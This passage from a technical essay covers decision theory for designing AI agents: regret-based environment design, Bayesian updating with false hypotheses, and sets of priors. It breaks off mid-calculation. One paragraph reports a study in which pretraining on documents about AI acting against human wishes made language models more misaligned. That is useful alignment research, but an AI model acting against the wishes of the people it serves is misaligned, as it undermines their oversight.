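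PAIRED's win over the uniform prior here is weak support for the claim that no short prior would work. Random blocks almost never form corridors, so training on the uniform prior prepared agents poorly for mazes. A short program can generate random mazes with corridors, and a designer who expected her robot to face mazes could have trained it on those. PAIRED mainly helps a designer who doesn't know what environments her robot will face.

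Dennis's appendices describe some versions that worked less well. In one, the adversary chose what to put on each tile of the grid in turn. The mazes that agents learned to solve then had an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 in the version the researchers kept. Dennis suspects that an untrained adversary of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, for which it gets no reward and so no hint about how to improve.

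Two other versions gave the role of antagonist to whichever agent was currently doing best. They produced agents that did worse on the test mazes than those trained with standard PAIRED. This fits the theorem, since an adversary can't coordinate with an antagonist that keeps changing, but the comparison covers only one kind of task.

The researchers also tested a simulated hopping robot, with the adversary applying forces to its joints. The limit on these forces rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the minimax adversary made the task impossible and drove the robot's reward to zero, so maximin failed for the same reason as in a sealed maze. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible, and the robots trained with it coped better when the researchers varied the robot's mass and the friction. The minimax adversary might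 have done better with a well-chosen limit on its strength, but the designer would have had to know where to set it.

### Searching for good levels

Later methods did better by dropping the learned adversary. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) studied a simpler method, prioritised level replay, which generates random levels, stores those that seem most useful for learning, and returns the agent to them. The original version also trained the agent on each new random level. Jiang and colleagues scored levels by estimated regret and let the agent learn only from the stored ones. They proved that this robust version leads to a minimax regret policy at equilibrium.

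If the agent learns from random levels too, its worst regret can exceed the best possible by up to

$$2(1-p)(B^{+}-B^{-})$$

where *p* is the share of practice on stored levels and *B*⁺ and *B*⁻ are the highest and lowest payoffs. When half the practice is on stored levels, this is the entire range of payoffs, so the guarantee is empty.

The robust version also did better in experiments, although it learned from less data. In the mazes, both versions beat PAIRED's 3-billion-step results in fewer than 250 million steps. On a set of 20 simulated Formula One tracks, the robust version beat the original with half as many policy updates.

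PAIRED did badly on the racing task. Its adversary found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist ended up driving poorly even on simple ones. Adding replay helped, but PAIRED still did worse than training on uniformly random tracks. So training based on the principle of insufficient reason worked better than a method with a minimax regret guarantee. Jiang and colleagues point out that random tracks sometimes contain hairpin turns like those on real circuits, and that the car gets rewards all along the track, which makes learning easier. They also stress that their theorems don't show that training will reach an equilibrium.

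Random search becomes less effective when interesting levels are rare. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces ACCEL, a method that makes small changes to stored levels, such as adding or removing a block, and keeps the changed levels that have high estimated regret. ACCEL starts from empty rooms and builds up to complicated mazes. Its agents solved nearly all the test mazes, averaged over the middle half of the results, while agents trained with robust replay solved under 80%.

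ACCEL also did well with a two-legged walking robot. An earlier system, POET, had used minimax adversaries for this task and had to rely on hand-set limits, keeping only levels where the robot scored between 50 and 300. ACCEL reached levels of similar complexity without such limits, using less than 0.05% as much interaction with the simulator.

Learned adversaries may still be viable. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that PAIRED can match the replay methods if the learners get a bonus for varied behavior and the students also learn by imitation. In *COvolve* (2026), language models generate both the environments and the policies, as opponents in a zero-sum game. But the theoretical guarantee is still conditional. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the student can solve every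 solvable level if the student and teacher reach equilibrium and the rewards separate success clearly enough from failure.

### What stands in for regret

All these methods estimate regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that true regret can't be computed in complex environments because that requires the optimal policy. PAIRED compares two students, and two other estimates are common. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which results exceed the agent's predictions, counting shortfalls as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the agent's predicted payoff from the highest payoff it has achieved on the level.

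Two simple levels show how far these estimates can be from regret. In the first, the agent gets 1 or 0 on a fair coin flip, whatever it does. The second is a maze that the agent has never solved, with a best payoff of 1. Suppose the agent's predictions are accurate, so it expects 0.5 in the first level and 0 in the second. Suppose also that each student gets four attempts under PAIRED.

| Level | True regret | PAIRED's estimate | Positive value loss | Maximum Monte Carlo |
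|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Solvable but unsolved maze | 1 | 1 if the antagonist always solves it, 0 if it never does | 0 | 0 |

In the coin-toss level, luck raises all three estimates even though the agent has no room to improve. PAIRED compares the antagonist's best score with the protagonist's average. With four tosses, the antagonist wins at least once with probability 15/16, while the protagonist averages 1/2. A teacher that maximises any of these estimates could send the agent back to the coin toss indefinitely.

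In the unsolved maze, the last two estimates miss the regret completely. A teacher that relies on them would never choose this maze for practice, and training could settle on an agent that can't solve it. The theorem that the agent solves every solvable level is about true regret, so it doesn't apply to these estimates.

Both estimates tend to be high on levels the agent sometimes solves. A newer score, learnability, is designed to identify such levels directly. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Rutherford and colleagues that generates a large batch of random levels, scores them, and trains the agent on a mixture of high-scoring levels and new random ones. *DiscoGen* bases its own environment-design tasks on this method, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* also uses learnability to select levels.

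Learnability doesn't solve the coin-toss problem, because an agent will always win some tosses and lose others. It may be a good way to teach, but it is no longer tied to a decision rule, so it doesn't specify what the designer wants. A designer who asks for minimax regret cares about every level where the agent could do better, including those it can't yet solve at all. Learnability gives no weight to those unsolved levels until the agent starts to make progress on them.

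### When the largest regret cannot shrink

Minimax regret can also leave an agent with faults that it could easily correct, even if the teacher knows the true regret. Suppose that in some levels the goal is behind one of two identical doors, and the agent has time to open only one. An agent that knew the right door would earn 1, but this one can only guess, so its regret is at least 0.5 for at least one position of the goal. Suppose also that its regret in ordinary mazes is 0.4, although it could learn to solve them perfectly. Its largest regret is 0.5 whether or not it learns to, so its policy already satisfies minimax regret. The teacher also keeps choosing the door levels over the mazes, because regret is higher there.

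*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) proposes to solve the problem in stages. After the first equilibrium, a new teacher looks for the largest regret among the levels that the first teacher didn't use, while the agent keeps its performance on the earlier ones. This continues until the teachers have covered every level. In the example, the second stage would cover the mazes. Each stage provably keeps the original worst-case guarantee and never increases the worst regret on the remaining levels.

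In every situation it can reach, the final policy also acts like an agent that updates by Bayes' rule from a prior over levels. This fits with Wald's theorem, which already implied that a Bayesian could imitate a sensible worst-case policy. The prior comes from the regret game between teacher and student, so the designer doesn't have to write it.

### When practice distorts beliefs about chance

Training on difficult levels can give an agent false beliefs about how common those levels are. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that practises on icy roads. Ice is rare and hard to see in advance, so a teacher that selects levels with high regret will produce many icy roads. The car may then learn to drive slowly in all weather.

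For example, suppose ice covers 2% of road sections. Driving fast is worth 1 on a dry section and −9 on an icy one, while driving slowly is worth 0.6 on either. The car should therefore drive fast if the probability of ice is below 4%. Frost appears on the verge beside 90% of icy sections and 10% of dry ones.

| Share of icy sections | Probability of ice, with frost | Probability of ice, without frost | Best policy |
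|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (real roads) | 16% | 0.2% | Slow down only for frost |
| 50% (practice) | 90% | 10% | Always drive slowly |

On real roads, the first policy averages 0.93 and the second 0.60. The car has learned the right response to its practice environment, but training there has in effect given it the wrong prior for real roads.

The distortion does harm only if facts that matter are still uncertain when the agent has to act. A robot with a full view of its maze, for example, doesn't need to know how common such mazes are.

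The simplest remedy is to let ice occur at its natural rate, but then the car gets little practice with it. Jiang and colleagues instead correct what the agent learns from each step:

1. The teacher picks a level as before, and the agent drives on it.
2. At each moment, the algorithm calculates the probabilities of the possible states of the road, given what the agent has seen and the true rate of ice.
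3. It draws a state from these probabilities and simulates the agent's next action from there.
4. The agent learns from this simulated result, whatever the road was really like in the chosen level.

In the example, a car that sees no frost learns from an icy road in only 0.2% of cases, even if the teacher has chosen an icy section. But once the car starts to skid, ice is nearly certain, so it still gets plenty of practice at recovering from skids.

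The method is called SAMPLR. Jiang and colleagues prove that at equilibrium, its policy is the best one for the true distribution after any series of observations the agent might get in training. As in the proof in favour of Bayes' rule, the agent can choose its action separately for each series, so it doesn't matter how often the teacher makes each one occur. In two test domains where robust replay failed, SAMPLR produced robust agents.

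The regret-seeking teacher now determines only what the agent practises, while Bayes' rule and the true distribution determine what the agent learns from it. So the designer again has an agent that acts as a Bayesian would, at least about chance events. But she must know how common ice is, or estimate it from samples, and this is part of the prior that she chose a worst-case method to avoid specifying. She also needs a simulator that she can reset to any state.

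### Agents told what they will achieve

A designer can also train an agent on records of past behavior. One such agent, called a return-conditioned policy, learns which actions tended to come before each total payoff. The designer then asks it for a high payoff, in effect telling it "you will earn 10," and it does whatever an agent that earned 10 would probably have done.

This can go badly wrong if payoffs depend on luck. Suppose there are records of 1,000 episodes. In half of them the agent took a safe option worth 6, and in the other half it took a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. About 150 episodes ended with a payoff of 10, and all of them were gambles, so the agent gambles every time when asked for 10 and earns 3 on average. If the designer had asked for 6, the agent would have taken the safe option and earned 6 every time.

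Both readings of self-referential claims lead to the same mistake. On the agent-referential reading, an agent considering the gamble discards the worlds where it loses, so it expects 10. On the strategy-referential reading, the only consistent pair is to gamble and be certain of winning. The theory describes what an agent should do if it accepts the claim, but the claim can still be false. Here it is false 70% of the time, and unlike a self-fulfilling claim, it doesn't become more likely when the agent believes it.

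The method is safer when luck doesn't affect payoffs, because an action that once earned 10 will earn it again in the same situation. When luck does affect them, the designer can label each episode with the average payoff of the action taken instead of the payoff it actually received. Gambles are then labeled 3 and safe choices 6, so the agent takes the safe option when she asks for the highest label. This is a version of the rule that the designer should make a claim only if she would endorse the belief it produces.

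Language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of how AI systems behave, so these descriptions might be partly self-fulfilling. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with varying amounts of discussion of AI. When they added artificial documents about AI systems acting against human wishes, the models did so noticeably more. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

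This resembles the case of the investor for whom two opposite claims could each come true. Opposite descriptions of AI pushed the models in opposite directions, and each description became more accurate as a result. Tice and colleagues call the good version of this effect self-fulfilling alignment and recommend that developers consider it when choosing training text.

However, the investor believes a claim about herself and then chooses the best policy given that belief. A language model may simply learn to imitate the examples of good behavior in documents about well-behaved AI systems, without treating them as information about itself. The drop from 45% to 9% fits either explanation. Comparing the effect of these documents with that of similar ones about well-behaved people would help to distinguish between them. The practical advice holds either way, since a developer can use whichever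 text produces a well-behaved model. But the experiment supports Dennis's theory only if the models treat the descriptions as claims about themselves. The models were also much smaller than today's leading systems, which may respond to such text more strongly or more weakly.

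## Updating when every hypothesis is false

An agent that keeps learning after training starts with hypotheses that its designer or training gave it. In a complicated world, all of them are probably false. The proof in favour of Bayes' rule still applies here, but it shows only that updating is best according to the agent's own prior. The agent can do badly in the real world even when its problem is very simple.

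### When the closest hypothesis gives bad advice

As an illustration, suppose an agent bets on one of three outcomes, A, B or C, in each of many independent rounds. It earns 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise, and it sees the outcome either way. Its prior gives probability 1/2 to each of two hypotheses about how often the outcomes occur, both of which are wrong.

| | A | B | C | Best bet by these figures | How often that bet wins |
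|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frequencies | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A | 50% |
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | A | 50% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | C | 20% |

Hypothesis 1 ranks the outcomes correctly by probability but nearly rules out C. Each A multiplies the odds in its favour by 3, each B multiplies them by 1.3, and each C divides them by 50. Ten typical rounds contain five As, three Bs and two Cs, so the As and Bs together multiply the odds by about 534 and the Cs divide them by 2,500. After 100 rounds, the expected log-odds in favour of hypothesis 2 are about 15, or roughly five million to one. Hypothesis 1 is still ahead by luck in about one run in five at that stage, but in fewer than one in a hundred after 1,000 rounds.

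The agent therefore ends up betting on C and wins 20% of the time. Before learning anything, it would have bet on A, because averaged over its two hypotheses, A had a probability of 0.40 and C only 0.255. The evidence was free and the agent used it correctly, yet its winnings fell from 0.5 to 0.2 per round. Good's theorem still holds, because the agent expected to gain under its own prior. A designer who knew the true frequencies would count the lost 0.3 as misspecification error.

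The log-odds are a sum of independent terms, one for each round, so by the law of large numbers their average approaches its expected value. With a finite list of hypotheses, the posterior therefore settles on the one with the highest expected log-likelihood, if there is a single best. This is also the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution *p*:

$$D(p\,\|\,h)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{h(x)}$$

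The divergence is 0.43 for hypothesis 1 and 0.27 for hypothesis 2. The divergence formula doesn't include payoffs, so the action that is best under the closest hypothesis need not be the best action in reality.

Bayes' rule still limits how much worse the agent's predictions can be than those of its best hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and the posterior as the agent's trust in each. If the agent scores each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, its total can exceed any expert's by at most −ln π(*h*), where π(*h*) is that expert's prior probability. Here the limit is ln 2, or about 0.7, however many rounds there are. But they warn that the posterior may swing back and forth forever, and that estimates of averages and of causal structure may be badly wrong.

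*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which an agent swings between two false hypotheses. A coin is fair, but the agent thinks the probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. If 100 tosses give 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds in favour of 0.8 are 4^10 to one, or about a million to one. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven 37% of the time. If the tosses continue, tails will eventually lead by 10, and the agent will be just as sure of 0.2.

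### Scoring hypotheses by what they earn

A designer who cares about winning bets can have the agent weight its hypotheses by how well their advice does. The general rule is

$$\pi_n(h)\;\propto\;\pi_0(h)\,\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h,x_i)\Big)$$

where π₀ is the prior, ℓ(*h*, *x*) is the loss that hypothesis *h* incurs when *x* happens, and η is a number called the learning rate. The result is a loss-based posterior, also known as a Gibbs posterior. If the loss is −ln *h*(*x*) and η is 1, the formula is simply Bayes' rule.

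In the betting game, let a hypothesis's loss be 1 when the bet it implies fails and 0 when that bet wins. Over 100 rounds, hypothesis 1 has a total loss of about 50 and hypothesis 2 about 80. With a learning rate of 0.1, the odds in favour of hypothesis 1 are about e³, or 20 to 1, so the agent bets on A. Bad luck is also less likely to mislead the agent than before, because the expected gap of 30 losses is almost four times its standard deviation.

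The weights are no longer probabilities that a hypothesis is true. I don't think this is much of an objection here, since the ordinary posterior gave odds of five million to one in favor of a false hypothesis. A more practical difficulty is that someone has to choose the learning rate η. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling η, so the payoffs don't determine how fast the agent should learn.

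The weights also depend on the decision for which they were learned. Suppose the prize for correctly betting on C rises to 4. Betting on C is now worth 0.8 on average, against 0.5 for A. C is the best bet under hypothesis 2, but under hypothesis 1 it is worth only 0.04 on average, so A is still the best bet. An agent that learned its weights under the old prizes would now trust the wrong hypothesis. So a loss-based rule suits a designer who knows which decision the agent will face.

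### Learning more slowly

Another common change, called tempering, keeps the logarithmic loss but sets the learning rate η below 1. The agent raises each likelihood to the power η before applying Bayes' rule, so the data count for less. In the betting game, a rate of 0.4 reduces the expected log-odds after 100 rounds from 15 to 6, which still favors hypothesis 2. Tempering is useful for a different problem, in which the closest hypothesis would lead to good decisions but the ordinary posterior does not concentrate on it.

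Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), the shorter published version of the same paper, demonstrated this problem in linear regression, which predicts a number *Y* from a weighted sum of other numbers, called predictors. They gave a Bayesian 51 models to average over. The simplest used no predictors, the next used one, and so on up to 50. Every model assumed that the random noise in *Y* was equally large everywhere.

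For each observation, the simulation tossed a fair coin. On heads, all the predictors and *Y* were 0. On tails, the predictors were random, and *Y* was 0.1 times the sum of the first four plus noise with a variance of 1/20. So the list of models included one with the correct four predictors, and only the assumption about noise was wrong. The zeros look harmless because they fit the correct formula exactly.

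Over 30 runs, the ordinary posterior favoured models with far too many predictors and was overconfident about its accuracy. The 2014 version reports that the posterior's average squared error over the first 100 observations was about three times that of the best available hypothesis. The posterior eventually recovered, but took longer when the list grew to 100 predictors. On control data with even noise, it performed very well with either list.

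The trouble comes from averaging complicated models, which can agree with one another at zero and disagree elsewhere. Their average then makes narrow predictions at zero and wide ones elsewhere, as if the noise varied in size, which no single model on the list allows. The average therefore gets a better logarithmic score than the best single model, although the models in it predict *Y* badly. In one run, after about 90 observations, its lead had a probability below e⁻³⁰ under the agent's own prior. An agent could take such a score as a sign that its model is wrong, but Bayes' rule has no step for acting on it.

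Grünwald's remedy, SafeBayes, chooses the learning rate from the data:

1. It tries a range of rates, from 1 down to 1/256 in this experiment.
2. For each rate, it goes through the data in order and forms the tempered posterior from the observations so far.
3. It scores each hypothesis separately on the next observation, and averages these scores using the posterior weights.
4. It picks the rate with the lowest total loss.

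Scoring the hypotheses separately matters because it gives no credit to an average that does better than its members. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose the rate in the usual Bayesian way, by scoring the average, the method failed. SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations to reach the same accuracy as on the control data, which is about the best one could hope for when half the observations contain almost no information. In a related test with curves and 100 data points, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4.

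They admit that they chose the data to cause trouble, and the effect was smaller when the easy observations varied a little. But they cite preliminary work by Rianne de Heide that found the same pattern in temperatures at Seattle airport and in London air pollution. Several standard alternatives for choosing a model also did badly in their experiments, so the problem is not unique to Bayesians. A designer who cares about squared error has some reason to prefer tempering here, and she would lose little by it if her model turned out to be right.

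### The even and odd bits

A false belief about one part of the world can also interfere with what an agent learns about another. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, gave Filan an example in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. An agent watches a sequence of bits. One of its hypotheses describes the rule for the even-numbered bits correctly, but none correctly describes how the odd-numbered bits behave. Kosoy says the agent may then fail to learn the rule for the even bits too.

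For example, suppose 90% of the even bits are 1, and half of the odd bits are 1, in an order that the agent can't predict. The agent has two hypotheses, that every bit is 1 with probability 0.9 and that every bit is a fair coin toss. Ten typical even bits favour the 0.9 hypothesis by about 40 to 1, but ten typical odd bits favour the coin-toss hypothesis by about 165 to 1. The agent therefore becomes convinced that all the bits are coin tosses, and it never exploits the pattern in the even ones.

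This failure happens only because each hypothesis ties the even bits to the odd ones. If every hypothesis treated the odd bits as independent fair coin tosses, those bits would multiply every likelihood by the same number and so would not affect the posterior, however they actually behaved. Kosoy's remark that an assumption of uniform odd bits leads to this failure is therefore too broad. A designer who knows which bits are unpredictable can protect the agent by modelling those bits separately from the rest, but a designer who doesn't know can't make that separation in advance. Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis describe the even bits without specifying the odd ones.

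### Why not add more hypotheses?

One could object that these agents can keep Bayes' rule and only need better priors, and I think this is right for small problems. A prior over every possible set of frequencies for A, B and C is easy to write, and with it the betting agent would learn to bet on A. The coin's owner can allow every probability of heads between 0.2 and 0.8. A designer who suspects uneven noise can add it to her regression model.

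But adding hypotheses reliably helps only if they cover what was missing. In the regression experiment, going from 50 to 100 possible predictors delayed the ordinary posterior's recovery, because the extra models shared the same false assumption. A designer who doesn't know what is wrong would have to add every mixture of the distributions already on the list to be safe. For ordinary regression, this means allowing the noise to be a mixture of any number of bell curves, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

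The Solomonoff prior is the extreme version of a broad prior. It gives some weight to every computer program that could generate the observations. Over all its predictions, an agent with this prior does nearly as well as any computable predictor. However, Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known optimality results for its actions assume that the truth is in the prior. An agent that is part of its world is also too small to use such a prior, so its designer has to decide how it should learn from hypotheses that are all false.

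### When a strange rule is Bayes' rule after all

Some rules that look non-Bayesian are equivalent to Bayes' rule with a wrong model. The umbrella device that moves to 0.5 after a rain forecast, when it should move to 0.63, is a useful test case. Suppose it correctly moves to 0.097 after a dry forecast. A Bayesian with the same prior of 0.3 would reach exactly these posteriors if it believed that the forecast was right on 84% of wet days and 64% of dry ones. (The forecast is actually right on 80% of both.)

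Bohren and Hauser (2023), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, work out when such a translation exists. They separate an agent's updating rule from what they call its forecast, meaning the probabilities it gives in advance to each posterior it might reach. The two together correspond to Bayes' rule with some model only if the average posterior the agent expects equals its prior. For the umbrella device, this requires it to expect a rain forecast on 50.4% of days:

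$$0.504\times0.5+0.496\times0.097\approx0.3$$

Rain forecasts actually come on 38% of days. If the device knows this and still plans to move to 0.5, its expected posterior is 0.25, and no model makes it a Bayesian. This is why the device in the earlier example could be led into a sure loss. A device that believed the wrong model would pay only 0.5 for the ticket on rain, so those bets would not guarantee it a loss. The two devices respond to the forecast in the same way and differ only in what they expect beforehand.

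Other update rules cannot be justified by any model the agent might have. For example, a device might raise its probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.5 after a forecast of rain, and to 0.4 after a forecast of dry weather, so that it becomes more confident of rain whichever forecast it receives. A Bayesian's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it could move to, weighted by how likely it thinks each forecast is, and no weighted average of 0.5 and 0.4 equals 0.3.

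The device with the wrong model could discover its mistake by counting rain forecasts, since it expects them on half of all days. Bohren and Hauser call a wrong model introspection-proof if even unlimited data would not reveal a mismatch between the forecasts it predicts and those that occur. The device could have such a model only if it moved to about 0.18 after a dry forecast, so that its average posterior was 0.3 at the true rate of rain forecasts, 38%. Bohren and Hauser find that many simple updating rules have no introspection-proof model.

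The rules that designers use for false hypotheses can also be equivalent to Bayes' rule applied to different hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen show that, at a low enough learning rate, tempering is equivalent to ordinary updating on an altered set of hypotheses, in which the one that was closest to the truth is exactly true. In the betting game, weighting by wins and losses with a learning rate of ln 2.5, about 0.92, gives the same weights as Bayes' rule would if hypothesis 1 stated the true frequencies. Each A favours hypothesis 1 by 2.5 to 1, each C counts against it by the same factor, and each B changes nothing. The designer would need to know the true frequencies to write that corrected hypothesis, whereas she can use the payoff rule if she can tell which bets won.

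## Updating when the agent holds a set of priors

A designer who expects any single prior to be wrong can give her agent a set of priors. Suppose she judges each policy by its lowest expected utility over this set, and wants the agent to follow the policy whose lowest expected utility is highest. This is maximin applied to priors instead of worlds. The agent can miss the guarantee she wanted if it learns in the obvious way, by correctly updating every prior by Bayes' rule and then taking the action with the best worst case over the posteriors.

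### A bet on a fair coin

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and then a second coin whose bias nobody knows. The agent learns only whether the two coins match. It can then accept or refuse a bet that wins 3 if the fair coin landed heads and loses 2 if it landed tails. The agent's set of priors contains one prior for each probability *b*, from 0 to 1, that the second coin lands heads.

| Policy | Expected payoff | Lowest expected payoff |
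|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accept only if the coins match | 2.5*b* − 1 | −1 |
| Accept only if they differ | 1.5 − 2.5*b* | −1 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 |

Choosing among these policies at random can't guarantee more than 0.5 either, so the designer wants the agent to accept every time.

If the coins match, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the fair coin landed heads as

$$\frac{0.5\,b}{0.5\,b+0.5\,(1-b)}=b$$

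If they differ, the probability is 1 − *b*. Before the observation, the probability of heads was 1/2 under every prior. Afterwards, it ranges from 0 to 1 across the priors, whichever observation the agent made. In the worst case, accepting now leads to a certain loss of 2, so the agent refuses and earns 0.

Statisticians call this widening of the range *dilation*. Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied in 1993 which sets of priors are prone to it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with Ramsey and Good's result that free information is worth having. The updating agent can count on 0.5 if it never learns whether the coins match and on 0 if it does, so it would pay almost 0.5 to avoid finding out. A Bayesian with any single prior from the set would pay nothing to avoid finding out. With *b* at 0.9, for example,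 she could raise her expected payoff from 0.5 to 1.25 by accepting only after a match.

The agent goes wrong by guarding against two things that can't both be true. After a match, the worst case is a second coin that always lands tails. After a mismatch, it is one that always lands heads. If *V*<sub>P</sub>(*o*) is the expected utility of the policy's action after observation *o* under prior *P*, then

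$$\min_{P}\sum_o P(o)\,V_P(o)\;\ge\;\min_{P}\sum_o P(o)\,\min_{Q}V_Q(o)$$

The designer cares about the left side, which is 0.5 for always accepting. The updating agent acts on the right side, which is −2, because it picks a new worst prior *Q* after each observation. The agent therefore knows in advance that it will abandon the plan it now thinks best, which decision theorists call dynamic inconsistency.

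### When the agent should ignore what it sees

In the coin bet, the agent does best by acting as if it had seen nothing. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2004), asked when this is true in general. In their example, a doctor is deciding whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis, and knows how common each disease is. She then learns the patient's address, which may be related to the disease in some way she knows nothing about. They prove that ignoring the address gives her the best guarantee under three conditions:

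- She has no probabilities over the priors in her set.
- The set contains every possible relationship between address and disease that fits the known frequencies of the diseases.
- The payoff of a treatment depends on the disease and not on the address.

The coin bet doesn't meet the second condition, because the probabilities of heads after a match and after a mismatch must add up to 1. But *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) gives a weaker condition that the bet meets. For each probability the agent thinks the event might have, the set must contain at least one prior that gives the event that probability and makes the observation irrelevant to it. In the coin bet, this is the prior on which the second coin is fair, so a match is no evidence about the first. No policy can average more than 0.5 under that prior, and always accepting averages 0.5 under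 every prior in the set, so no policy can guarantee a higher average.

The result fails once the agent knows enough about the relationship. If *b* is at least 0.7, the agent should accept only after a match, which guarantees 0.75, and updating every prior leads it to do so. The third condition also matters, because if the stakes double after a match, the best plan is to accept every bet after a mismatch and half of those after a match. This guarantees 0.5, whereas always accepting could lose 0.5 on average and updating earns 0.

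Grünwald and Halpern use the Monty Hall problem to show that sometimes neither updating on an observation nor ignoring it is right. You pick one of three doors, hoping for a car, and the host opens another door that hides a goat. Nobody knows how he chooses which door to open when the car is behind yours. However he chooses, you win two thirds of the time if you always switch to the remaining door. Grünwald and Halpern add a small extra penalty for switching to a losing door.

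In this case, an agent that updates every prior switches slightly less than half the time, so it wins only about half the time. Whichever door the host opens, the agent guards against the possibility that he opens that door whenever he can. An agent that ignores which door he opened assigns equal probability to all three doors, so it stays put to avoid the penalty for switching and wins a third of the time.

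Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict with two games against a bookie. In one, the bookie picks a prior from the set before anyone sees the observation, and the agent's best response is the plan with the best guarantee. In the other, the bookie picks after seeing the observation, and updating every prior is right. The designer must therefore decide whether anything in the agent's environment could react to the observation. In the coin bet, nothing can, because someone has already tossed the second coin.

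A Bayesian might have the doctor put a prior over the possible relationships and learn from past patients. Grünwald and Halpern (2004) tested a uniform prior of this kind when data are scarce. In one example, two outcomes are equally common, one kind of mistake causes 1.4 times as much loss as the other, and the extra information is actually irrelevant. After four earlier cases, the Bayesian has about a 35% chance of seeing an accidental pattern strong enough to change her decision, and her expected loss is about 14% higher than if she had ignored the information.

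But the difference is only 0.07, and if the information revealed the outcome, the agent that ignored it would lose 0.5 more than the Bayesian. Ignoring information therefore suits a designer who cares about the worst expected loss and expects the agent to have few cases to learn from.

### Changing the set or changing the update

The agent could avoid the conflict by working out its whole plan in advance, but it would then lose one advantage of an updating rule, which is that nobody has to list a response to every possible observation. Economists have therefore looked for updating rules that lead the agent to make the same choices as the plan.

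Epstein and Schneider's 2003 solution is to allow only rectangular sets of priors. As Grünwald and Halpern describe it, a set is rectangular if it contains every prior made by taking the probabilities of the observations from one member and the posterior for each observation from any member. A single prior can then give the worst posterior after every observation, so the updating agent no longer guards against an impossible combination of posteriors. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, with a rectangular set, any policy that is best after updating was also best in advance.

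To make her set of priors rectangular in the coin bet, the designer has to add a prior that combines the worst posterior after a match with the worst posterior after a mismatch. Under that prior, the fair coin always lands tails, so she has given up the one thing she knew, that the first coin was fair. The agent is now consistent, but only because it also refuses the bet when it plans in advance. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* adds that Epstein and Schneider could apply their rule only to a limited range of observations, because their consistency requirement would otherwise have reduced the theory to ordinary expected utility.

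*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) lets the update depend on the original plan instead. The agent keeps only some of its priors and applies Bayes' rule to those. The priors it keeps depend on the observation, the options it had and the option it chose. In the coin bet, for example, it could keep only the priors with *b* of at least 0.5 after a match, and those with *b* of at most 0.5 after a mismatch. Accepting is then worth at least 0.5 in both cases, so the agent carries out its plan.

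The drawback is that the agent's posteriors depend on the decision it faces, as well as on its priors and the evidence. A match is no reason to rule out a second coin biased towards tails, and the agent drops that possibility only because it would upset the plan. If the bet had been on tails at the same odds, the agent would have had to drop coins strongly biased towards heads after the same observation. The designer therefore can't install one set of beliefs and reuse it for every decision. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) acknowledges this complication, but provides algorithms that it describes as easy to implement.

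### How infra-Bayesianism keeps track of other branches

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, combines sets of priors with a new kind of update. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa present it as a solution to the problem of learning when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. They now recommend that newcomers start with Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

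In the simplest version, each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The hypothesis that all the even-numbered bits in a sequence are 0, for example, is the set of all distributions that make this certain, whatever they imply about the odd bits. The agent has an ordinary prior *w* over hypotheses and takes the worst case within each one:

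$$V(\pi)=\sum_h w(h)\,\min_{P\in h}\mathbb{E}_P[U(\pi)]$$

On the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Kosoy why a Bayesian couldn't average the distributions in each set. She replied that any average the agent could compute would also make definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits. A Bayesian agent is in effect certain that the whole world is simple enough for it to model, and this is false. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified, even a part that no program could predict.

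Updating every distribution in such a set would bring back the problem with the coin bet. Kosoy and Appel therefore have the agent also keep, for each distribution, the probability it gave the observation and a constant equal to the utility the agent expected from the branches that didn't occur, given what it would have done there.

Suppose the coins match, and the agent would have accepted the bet if they had differed. The calculation for three values of *b* is as follows.

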